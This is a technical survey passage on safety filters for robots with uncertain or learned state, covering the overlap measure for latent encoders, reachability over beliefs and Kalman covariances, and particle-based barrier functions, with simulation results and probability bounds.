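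### Counting the safe actions a latent state costs

The fiber defect requires true states and a margin function, but a robot's records may contain only observations, actions and outcomes. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose a measure, the overlap, that needs only such records. They label a recorded transition unsafe if the action, followed by the backup policy, leads to a failure. They group similar latent states and actions into cells, because two camera images almost never produce the same latent state. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

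The overlap is the smallest share of safe transitions that a filter with one decision per cell must refuse if it accepts no unsafe transition in the data. To see this, let cell $j$ hold $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ unsafe transitions. The filter has to refuse every cell with $b_j\ge1$, and it then refuses all the safe transitions in those cells. Its share of refusals is therefore at least

$$\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

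which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly these cells reaches this minimum, so no larger bound is possible.

Take four cells with 100 safe and 10 unsafe transitions between them:

| Cell | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 4 |
| D | 10 | 5 |

A filter that accepts no unsafe transitions must refuse B, C and D, which contain 60 of the 100 safe transitions. Thirty of those 60 are in B and are refused because of a single unsafe transition there. A filter that may accept one unsafe transition in ten can also accept B, so it refuses only 30 safe transitions.

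The result also depends on the size of the cells. If every transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder, so the measure can compare encoders only at the same resolution. A trained classifier can do better than the bound because it can make different decisions within a cell, but it still can't separate two states on the same fiber.

### A block in a maze

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian used the overlap to compare three encoders in a simulated maze. A planner pushes a ball toward a goal, and a randomly placed block is in its way. The encoders receive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so only the images show the block. If the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. An action is unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block while moving or braking.

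The first encoder comes from the planner's world model, which was trained without safety labels. The second comes from the same kind of model, but one also trained to predict those labels. The third is a separate encoder trained only on safety data. The researchers trained the same kind of classifier on each latent state and used conformal calibration to limit accepted unsafe actions to about 2 percent.

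| | Planner's encoder | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, all | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions accepted, block only | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

The last two rows show how an average can hide failures on a particular hazard. All three filters met the target for unsafe actions overall, but the filter on the planner's encoder accepted more than five times as many block hazards as the one on the separate encoder. Suppose 100 of 1,000 unsafe actions involve the block, and a filter accepts 15 of these and 3 of the other 900. It accepts 1.8 percent of all unsafe actions but 15 percent of those that involve the block. Calibration can't detect this unless someone counts the block hazards separately.

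A further test used 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair had the same ball and the same action, but the block's position differed, which made the action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The filter on the separate encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86 percent of pairs, and the filter on the jointly trained encoder did so in 10 percent. The filter on the planner's encoder never classified both scenes correctly, because it refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116.

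The planner's encoder was trained with the action-recovery loss of Toso and colleagues. That loss encourages an encoder to keep information about what actions can change, such as the ball's motion. No action moves the block, so the loss doesn't encourage the encoder to keep information about it.

The separate encoder ranked first by overlap, but the overlap greatly overstated how many safe actions would be refused with the other two. It implied 95 percent, while their classifiers refused about 30 percent. Refusals also depend on how easily a classifier can use the information. A classifier given the true positions of the ball and the block refused 26 percent of safe actions, more than the one using the separate encoder.

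Without a filter, the planner reached 72 percent of the reachable goals, but 48 percent of all runs ended in a collision. With the filter on the separate encoder, it reached the same share of goals and collided in about 7 percent of runs. The other two filters cut collisions to 4 percent or less, but largely by stopping the ball, so the planner reached only 39 percent of goals with the filter on its own encoder and 32 percent with the jointly trained one. The calibration does not cover these runs, because its data came from random actions rather than the planner's.

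### Why the labels helped one encoder more than another

The safety readout cut the fiber defect of the cart-pole encoders by a factor of about 25, while joint training in the maze barely changed the overlap. The readout's task was easier because its loss term penalised every error in the cart's position, the variable that decides safety, and had ten times the weight of each of the other loss terms. The position was also one of only four numbers that the encoder received. Even without the readout, a linear function of the latent state could reproduce it to within about 14 centimetres.

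The maze labels recorded only whether an action was safe. The walls never move, so the ball's position and velocity are probably enough to predict most collisions. Once the label predictor had learned the walls, only its remaining errors could train the encoder to extract the block from the images. The label loss was also not weighted more heavily than the prediction and action-recovery losses. Those losses allow the encoder to keep the block, because a stationary object is easy to predict. A larger weight on the label loss might therefore have worked better.

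The separate encoder proves that the images and labels contained enough information, but not that separate training is necessary, because it also used a different type of network and learned to predict a braking time in addition to the labels. The results for the planner's encoder and the jointly trained one come from only one training run each, in a single maze.

A safety readout, like the infrared supervision in the wax experiment, requires an engineer to know which variable matters and to measure it during training. Outcome labels don't require this, but neither method can recover information the sensors miss during operation.

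## Reachability computed over beliefs, 2020 to 2026

Some hazards depend on variables that an engineer can name but sensors measure only inexactly, such as the distance to a wall. These cases do not require a learned state. A separate line of work keeps the designed variables and adds the controller's belief about them to the reachability problem, so that the value function accounts for how the belief will change.

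### Beliefs about other people

The earliest versions applied reachability to people rather than to the robot. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) treats predicting where a person may walk as a reachability problem. Paudel and Borquez describe the computation as running over both the person's state and a belief about the parameters of a model of that person.

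*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a belief of this kind to choose the robot's actions. In its main example, a car approaches someone crossing the road on foot or on a Segway. A pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, whereas a Segway rider can reach 8 metres per second but only in one direction. Earlier methods with a safety guarantee held the model of the person fixed over the whole horizon, as if the car would learn nothing more.

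Write $b$ for the belief, $a$ for the other person's action and $b^+$ for the belief after the car has observed $a$. Leaving out noise and the goal that the car has to reach, the value satisfies

$$V(x,b)=\min\Big\{l(x),\ \max_u\ \min_{a\in\mathcal A(x,b)} V\big(f(x,u,a),\,b^+\big)\Big\}.$$

The set $\mathcal A(x,b)$ contains the actions open to any type of person whose probability is at least a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20 percent and the probability that the person is riding a Segway has fallen to 10 percent. The computation then leaves out Segway speeds, but includes them again if the person's later movements raise the probability to at least 20 percent.

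The guarantee therefore depends on what Hu and colleagues call the inference hypothesis, which is that nobody acts in a way that only a type below the threshold could explain. A rider would violate it by travelling at walking pace until the car has almost ruled out that they are on a Segway, and then accelerating to 8 metres per second.

In a five-variable version, small enough to solve on a grid, the policy had no failures in 1,000 runs when the simulated person respected the hypothesis. When the person could also act like types with a probability as low as 5 percent, the policy failed in 3.3 percent of runs. A policy that always guarded against both types never failed, but took 6.3 seconds to finish instead of 4.7. An 18-variable version needed reinforcement learning, and its failure rate rose from 5.7 percent to 36.4 percent when the adversary ignored the hypothesis. Under the same two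 conditions, the learned policy that guarded against everything failed in 22.3 and 8.1 percent of runs, and it either failed or ran out of time in more than 84 percent.

In one of the 18-variable runs, the person alternated between walking and riding movements to hide whether they were on foot or on a Segway. The car turned left, which drew the person into moving in a direction a Segway can't go, and then passed safely on the other side. This is dual control in the sense used earlier, since the turn both steered the car and produced information about the person. However, the car still knew its own position and the person's exactly.

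### Verifying a controller together with its estimator

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, allow errors in the robot's own state, but they take the controller as given and ask only whether it is safe. The controller $\pi$ receives the estimate $x+e$, where $e$ can be any error within a bound. As in the search for images that make a camera-based controller fail, the closed loop has no free control. Its only inputs are the error and the disturbance:

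$$\dot x=f\big(x,\pi(x+e),d\big),\qquad H=\min_{d,\,e}\ \nabla V\cdot f\big(x,\pi(x+e),d\big).$$

There is no longer a maximum over $u$, so no control has to be chosen without knowing $x$, and existing solvers apply. Lin and colleagues leave controller design to future work because dropping the assumption that the state is known exactly changes the structure of the game.

The method, RoVer-CoRe, was tested on a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's offset and heading from camera images. With error bounds that covered 99.68 percent of the errors on test images, the aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds. With wider bounds that covered 99.7 percent, it was not, although changing the controller's two gains made it provably safe again. The guarantee does not cover errors outside the bounds.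 If the controller used one image a second and the errors were independent, about 6 percent of 20-second runs would include at least one error outside the narrower bounds.

In another test, a rover drives at night and estimates its position from camera images. While its headlights are off, the possible error in each position coordinate grows by 0.1 metres per second. Turning them on resets the error to zero but uses energy. For each state, Lin and colleagues computed how long the rover can drive in the dark before the growing error could carry it into the ordinary backward reachable tube, and the lights come on before that time runs out. They also searched for unsafe states by simulating 10,000 runs from every grid point with random errors, but this missed many states from which the worst errors lead to a collision.

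### The estimate and its covariance as the state

Paudel and Borquez let the reachability computation choose the actions as well. They divide the variables into those the controller knows exactly, $x$, and those that a given estimator tracks. The estimator is usually an extended Kalman filter, which applies the standard filter for linear systems to a nonlinear one by linearising around the current estimate. Its output is an estimate $\hat x$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variances of the errors and how they vary together. The state of the reachability problem becomes

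$$z=(x,\hat x,\Sigma),$$

and the controller knows all of it exactly.

The filter moves the estimate as the model predicts and corrects it by a multiple of the innovation $e$, the difference between the actual measurement and the one that the estimate predicts:

$$\dot{\hat x}=g(\hat x,u)+Ke,\qquad K=\Sigma C^{\top}R^{-1},$$

$$\dot\Sigma=A\Sigma+\Sigma A^{\top}+Q-\Sigma C^{\top}R^{-1}C\Sigma.$$

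The matrices $A$ and $C$ describe how the motion and the measurement change with the state near the estimate, and $Q$ and $R$ give the strength of the random motion and the sensor noise. The second line is the Riccati equation. Its terms with $A$ carry existing uncertainty forward through the motion, $Q$ adds new uncertainty, and the last term subtracts the uncertainty that the measurements remove.

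In the simplest case, the sensor directly measures one variable, and the variance $s$ obeys $\dot s=q-s^2/r$ and settles at $\sqrt{qr}$. For the pursuit game Air3D, Paudel and Borquez set $q=r=0.05$, so the variance of each position coordinate settles at 0.05, a standard deviation of 0.22 metres. A variance that starts at 0.001 reaches 0.038 within a second.

This growth is the reason to put $\Sigma$ into the state. Suppose the filter must keep the estimate three standard deviations clear of a collision radius of 0.25 metres. That requires a distance of 0.34 metres at the start and 0.84 metres a second later. A filter that enlarges the obstacle to account for only the present uncertainty would let the vehicle go where it will soon be too close.

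### Surprising measurements as an opponent

The measured values don't appear in the Riccati equation, so $\Sigma$ is predictable once the estimate and the controls are. The innovation is not. Corrections make the estimate better on average, but a single correction may reveal that the robot is much closer to the obstacle than the estimate suggested. Paudel and Borquez therefore treat $e$ as a second disturbance and confine each of its components to

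$$|e_i|\le\kappa\sqrt{S_{ii}},\qquad S=C\Sigma C^{\top}+R,$$

where $\kappa$ is a multiplier that the engineer chooses. They use 2 or 3. If $\Sigma$ and $Q$ are both zero, the gain $K$ is zero too, the innovation has no effect, and the problem reduces to ordinary reachability.

The bound, which the paper describes as deliberately conservative, is generous over a second but too tight over an instant. In continuous time the innovation is white noise, which has no finite range at any instant. With the Air3D settings and a settled covariance, the opponent can shift the estimate by 0.95 metres in a second along each axis, which is more than either vehicle travels in that time. Random corrections of the assumed strength would shift it by about 0.22 metres (one standard deviation). Over a hundredth of a second, the opponent can shift it by only 0.0095 metres, less than the typical random correction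 of 0.022 metres. The argument that the safety-preserving policy keeps $V$ positive therefore holds for the game with bounded innovations, but not strictly for the noise that a Kalman filter assumes.

### The enlarged failure set and the proof

The controller can't evaluate the margin at the true position $p$, so Paudel and Borquez evaluate it at the estimated position $\hat p$ and subtract an allowance:

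$$\ell(z)=l(\hat p)-L\,\kappa\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{pp})}.$$

Here $\Sigma_{pp}$ is the part of the covariance that concerns position, $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest eigenvalue, which is the variance in the most uncertain direction, and $L$ is the steepest slope of $l$, equal to 1 for a distance. The value function then solves the usual variational inequality over $z$, with $F$ for the rates at which all its components change:

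$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+\max_u\min_{d,\,e}\ \nabla V\cdot F(z,u,d,e),\ \ \ell(z)-V\Big\}=0,\qquad V(z,T)=\ell(z).$$

Paudel and Borquez print this equation without its second term, but that term enforces $V\le\ell$, which their proof requires. The action depends only on $z$, so the maximization yields one action for the whole belief, just as the car in front of an obstacle in an unknown lane had to use one action for every lane the obstacle might be in.

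Suppose $V(z,t)>0$ at some time. Since $V\le\ell$, the allowance is smaller than the margin at the estimate:

$$l(\hat p)>L\,\kappa\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{pp})}.$$

Let $\tilde p=p-\hat p$ be the position error, and suppose it lies in the ellipsoid $\|\Sigma_{pp}^{-1/2}\tilde p\|\le\kappa$. The longest half-axis of this ellipsoid is $\kappa\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_{pp})}$, so $\|\tilde p\|$ is at most that long. The margin can fall by at most $L\|\tilde p\|$ between the estimate and the true position, which gives

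$$l(p)\ \ge\ l(\hat p)-L\|\tilde p\|\ >\ 0.$$

The true state is therefore safe whenever the error is in the ellipsoid. If the error is Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma_{pp}$, the square of $\|\Sigma_{pp}^{-1/2}\tilde p\|$ has a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are position coordinates. In two dimensions,

$$\Pr\big[\text{safe at time }t\mid z\big]\ \ge\ 1-e^{-\kappa^2/2},$$

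which is 0.989 for $\kappa=3$ and 0.865 for $\kappa=2$. In three dimensions, $\kappa=3$ gives only 0.971.

The only property of $V$ that the proof uses is that $V$ is at most $\ell$, so a filter that only checked $\ell(z)>0$ would have the same bound at that moment. The reachability computation provides a way to keep $\ell$ positive afterwards, which such a filter might lack.

### Three simulated systems

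Paudel and Borquez compared their filter with three alternatives. One uses certainty equivalence. The other two subtract a fixed margin from the ordinary value function, one based on a settled level of uncertainty and the other on the largest level considered.

The third is a belief control barrier function, from *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (2023). It depends on the state estimate and its covariance rather than on the state, and the controller uses it to bound the probability of a safety violation. *Risk-Bounded Control with Kalman Filtering and Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2021) had already used confidence intervals for a Kalman filter's error to limit the risk to a car in dense motorway traffic. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (2026) derives an explicit probability of safety for a related discrete-time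 controller.

The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision. The ranges for Air3D cover three levels of initial uncertainty. All methods with a multiplier use $\kappa=3$.

| Filter | Air3D | Drone | Car with beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25–31% | 100% | 93% |
| Certainty equivalence | 24–30% | 71% | 61% |
| Fixed margin, settled uncertainty | 7–11% | 0.2% | 0.15% |
| Fixed margin, largest uncertainty | 4–7% | 0% | 0% |
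| Belief barrier function | 4–8% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Estimation-aware | 0.1–2.5% | 0% | 0% |

In Air3D, the pursuer knew the true state and made worst-case turns. Each filter had 7,500 runs at each level of uncertainty. Certainty equivalence barely helped, because the filter acted when the pursuer was already too close. The estimation-aware filter prevented almost all collisions, but it intervened in 91 to 100 percent of runs, compared with 53 to 86 percent for the larger fixed margin. Its backward reachable tube covered on average 14 to 37 times the area of the ordinary tube. Some of the improvement may therefore come from caution alone. Paudel and Borquez did not test a fixed margin large enough to intervene as often.

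The drone had to fly past an obstacle in worst-case wind while its position was uncertain. Its estimator, an H-infinity filter, is designed for worst-case rather than random noise and supplies an upper bound on the covariance, which is enough for the proof. In this test the bound stayed constant because it started at its steady-state value and doesn't depend on the drone's motion. The smaller fixed margin therefore enlarged the failure set by exactly the right amount, so the comparison isolates the effect of treating the innovation as adversarial. With $\kappa=2$, this treatment reduced collisions from 4.2 to 1.55 percent. With $\kappa=3$, it reduced them from four in 2,000 runs to none, with about 14 percent less total change to the controls. These gains are modest, and most of the improvement over certainty equivalence came from the margin.

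The car is the most informative case because its route affects its uncertainty. It measures its position with a beacon, whose noise grows with distance, and it never measures its heading. In the test it drove away from the beacon, past an obstacle, toward a goal. The filter with the larger fixed margin intervened immediately and in 49 percent of time steps. The estimation-aware filter intervened in 29 percent and changed the steering by 36 percent less in total. With the smaller fixed margin, the car had three collisions in 2,000 runs, and the filter changed the steering less than either of the others. To choose that margin, an engineer would have to work out in advance how uncertain the car would be near the obstacle, whereas the estimation-aware filter doesn't require choosing a margin.

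The belief barrier function failed here because its condition assumes that measurements always match the controller's predictions, a problem the innovation bound addresses. In 78 percent of runs, a measurement correction pushed the belief below the barrier. In 13 percent of time steps, no available steering satisfied the condition.

All these results come from simulations in which Paudel and Borquez made the noise large to make the estimator's effect visible. They trained the networks for a one-second horizon, but the runs lasted five to eight seconds. Unless the tubes had stopped growing within that one second, the theory does not guarantee that the policy could keep $V$ positive for a whole run.

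The same equations could in principle yield a policy that has a driver test the brakes. If the available braking is one of the estimated variables, it affects the speed only when the driver brakes. The matrix $A$ then depends on the action, and the variance of the braking estimate shrinks only after some braking. A value function over $z$ would include the benefit of this reduction if its horizon were long enough to cover the later stop. One second is too short, and Paudel and Borquez did not try such a case.

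### One instant and a whole journey

The probability bound applies to each moment separately, like the limit on unsafe beliefs that Ahmadi and colleagues used, so the risk can add up over a drive. It adds up faster when the estimation error changes more quickly. With $\kappa=3$ in two dimensions, the bound for a one-minute drive would be 1.1 percent if the error never changed, but 49 percent if it took a new, independent value every second. The theorem doesn't determine where a real drive falls between these two values.

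The value function doesn't settle this, because the smallest margin it keeps along a trajectory is that of the belief. The true position can leave the ellipsoid at any time, and each new error gives it another chance to do so. Paudel and Borquez name a guarantee for whole trajectories as the stronger goal, but they don't reach it.

In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026) aim for such a guarantee with barrier functions. They represent the belief as particles, each a possible state. The program moves the particles according to the model, adding separate random noise to each, and records the smallest margin each has had since the last measurement. A particle that enters the failure set therefore counts as unsafe until the next measurement, even if it leaves.

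If the particles are independent draws from the correct belief, the true trajectory is like one more particle, so conformal calibration applies. With 999 particles and an error rate of 1 percent, the controller must keep 990 of them safe, so it looks for one action that satisfies the barrier condition at all 990. If such an action exists at every moment until the next measurement, the true state stays safe throughout that interval with a probability of at least 99 percent.

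For a journey with $M$ measurements and an error rate of $\delta$ per interval, the bound is

$$\Pr[\text{safe throughout}]\ \ge\ (1-\delta)^M.$$

At five measurements a second, a ten-second run has 50 intervals, so an error rate of 1 percent per interval guarantees only a 61 percent probability of staying safe for the whole run. To guarantee 99 percent, the rate per interval must be about 0.02 percent. That takes almost 5,000 particles, and with only that many, the controller has to keep every one of them safe.

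Such a strict requirement can stop the robot from moving at all. In one simulated task, where a robot could find its position only by bumping into walls, Vahs and colleagues allowed an error rate of 10 percent per interval because the robot would not have moved from its initial belief under a stricter rate. The guaranteed probability of staying safe over 50 intervals is then only 0.5 percent, although the robot stayed safe in 87 to 97 percent of runs, depending on the settings.

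The bound across measurements also holds only if a new measurement never turns a safe belief into an unsafe one. Vahs and colleagues report that they never saw this happen. Paudel and Borquez represent such an event by a hostile innovation, and it pushed the belief barrier function off course in their car test. Neither method gives a complete guarantee for a journey, because Paudel and Borquez bound the risk only at each instant, and Vahs and colleagues bound it over an interval by assuming that such measurements never occur.

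Keeping the belief safe also doesn't ensure that the robot reaches its goal. In a task where the robot measured only its distance to an antenna, a simple controller with the safety filter stayed safe in 98 percent of runs but reached the goal in 5 percent. Vahs and colleagues added a controller, trained by reinforcement learning, that steers the robot toward informative places, and the robot then reached the goal safely in 95 percent of runs. The method also ran on a floating robot built to imitate a spacecraft. The robot located itself by bumping into walls, while the method used 8,000 particles and updated the safety filter 50 times a second.

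### The size of the belief

A covariance matrix for $n$ variables has $n(n+1)/2$ separate entries, because it is symmetric. Together with the estimate itself, the reachability problem has

$$n+\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

dimensions. Three estimated variables need 9, six need 27, and twelve, the number in a common model of a drone, need 90. Even nine are far beyond a grid, so Paudel and Borquez used DeepReach.

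Variables that the controller knows exactly add only one dimension each. Paudel and Borquez treated the simulated drone's speed and tilt as known and estimated only its two position coordinates, which kept the problem at 9 dimensions instead of 27. That is reasonable if the other sensors are much better than the position sensor, but it retains the original assumption of exact observation for every variable treated as known.

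The particle method avoids this growth. Its belief had more than 10,000 dimensions, but each particle moves independently and adds at most one condition to a small optimisation problem. However, the method doesn't compute the safe set. It needs a barrier function that an engineer has already found for the fully observed system, and it doesn't guarantee that one action will satisfy the conditions for all the particles that matter.

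### When the estimator misjudges its own errors

The bound of 0.989 requires $\Sigma$ to be the true covariance of the error, a property estimation theorists call consistency. If the filter reports standard deviations half as large as the true ones, an ellipsoid of three reported standard deviations extends only one and a half true ones, and the bound falls from 99 to 68 percent. Overstating the errors only adds caution. Extended Kalman filters can understate them because they linearise the motion, and a correct $R$ is hard to choose for a camera-based sensor whose errors depend on the scene.

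The shape of the distribution also matters. If the covariance is right but the errors aren't Gaussian, Chebyshev's inequality still limits the chance of leaving the ellipsoid to $n_p/\kappa^2$, where $n_p$ is the number of position coordinates. In two dimensions with $\kappa=3$, the guaranteed probability of staying inside it drops from 98.9 percent to 78 percent. Restoring 98.9 percent would take $\kappa\approx13.4$, which makes the allowance more than four times as large.

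A single Gaussian also describes some beliefs badly. For example, a robot in a building with two identical corridors may be in either one. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both may cause the safety filter to block almost all movement. More dangerously, an extended Kalman filter may converge on the wrong corridor with a small covariance, which violates the theorem's assumption even though the estimate appears precise. *Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (2023) extended belief barrier functions to particle filters, which can keep a group of particles in each corridor.

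Particles have a consistency problem too. The conformal argument holds only if they are independent draws from the true belief. Vahs and colleagues acknowledge that this is false when there are few particles and true only in the limit of infinitely many. Even with many, the draws come from the engineer's model of the motion and the sensor, so if that model covers only dry roads, no particle will show what happens on ice.
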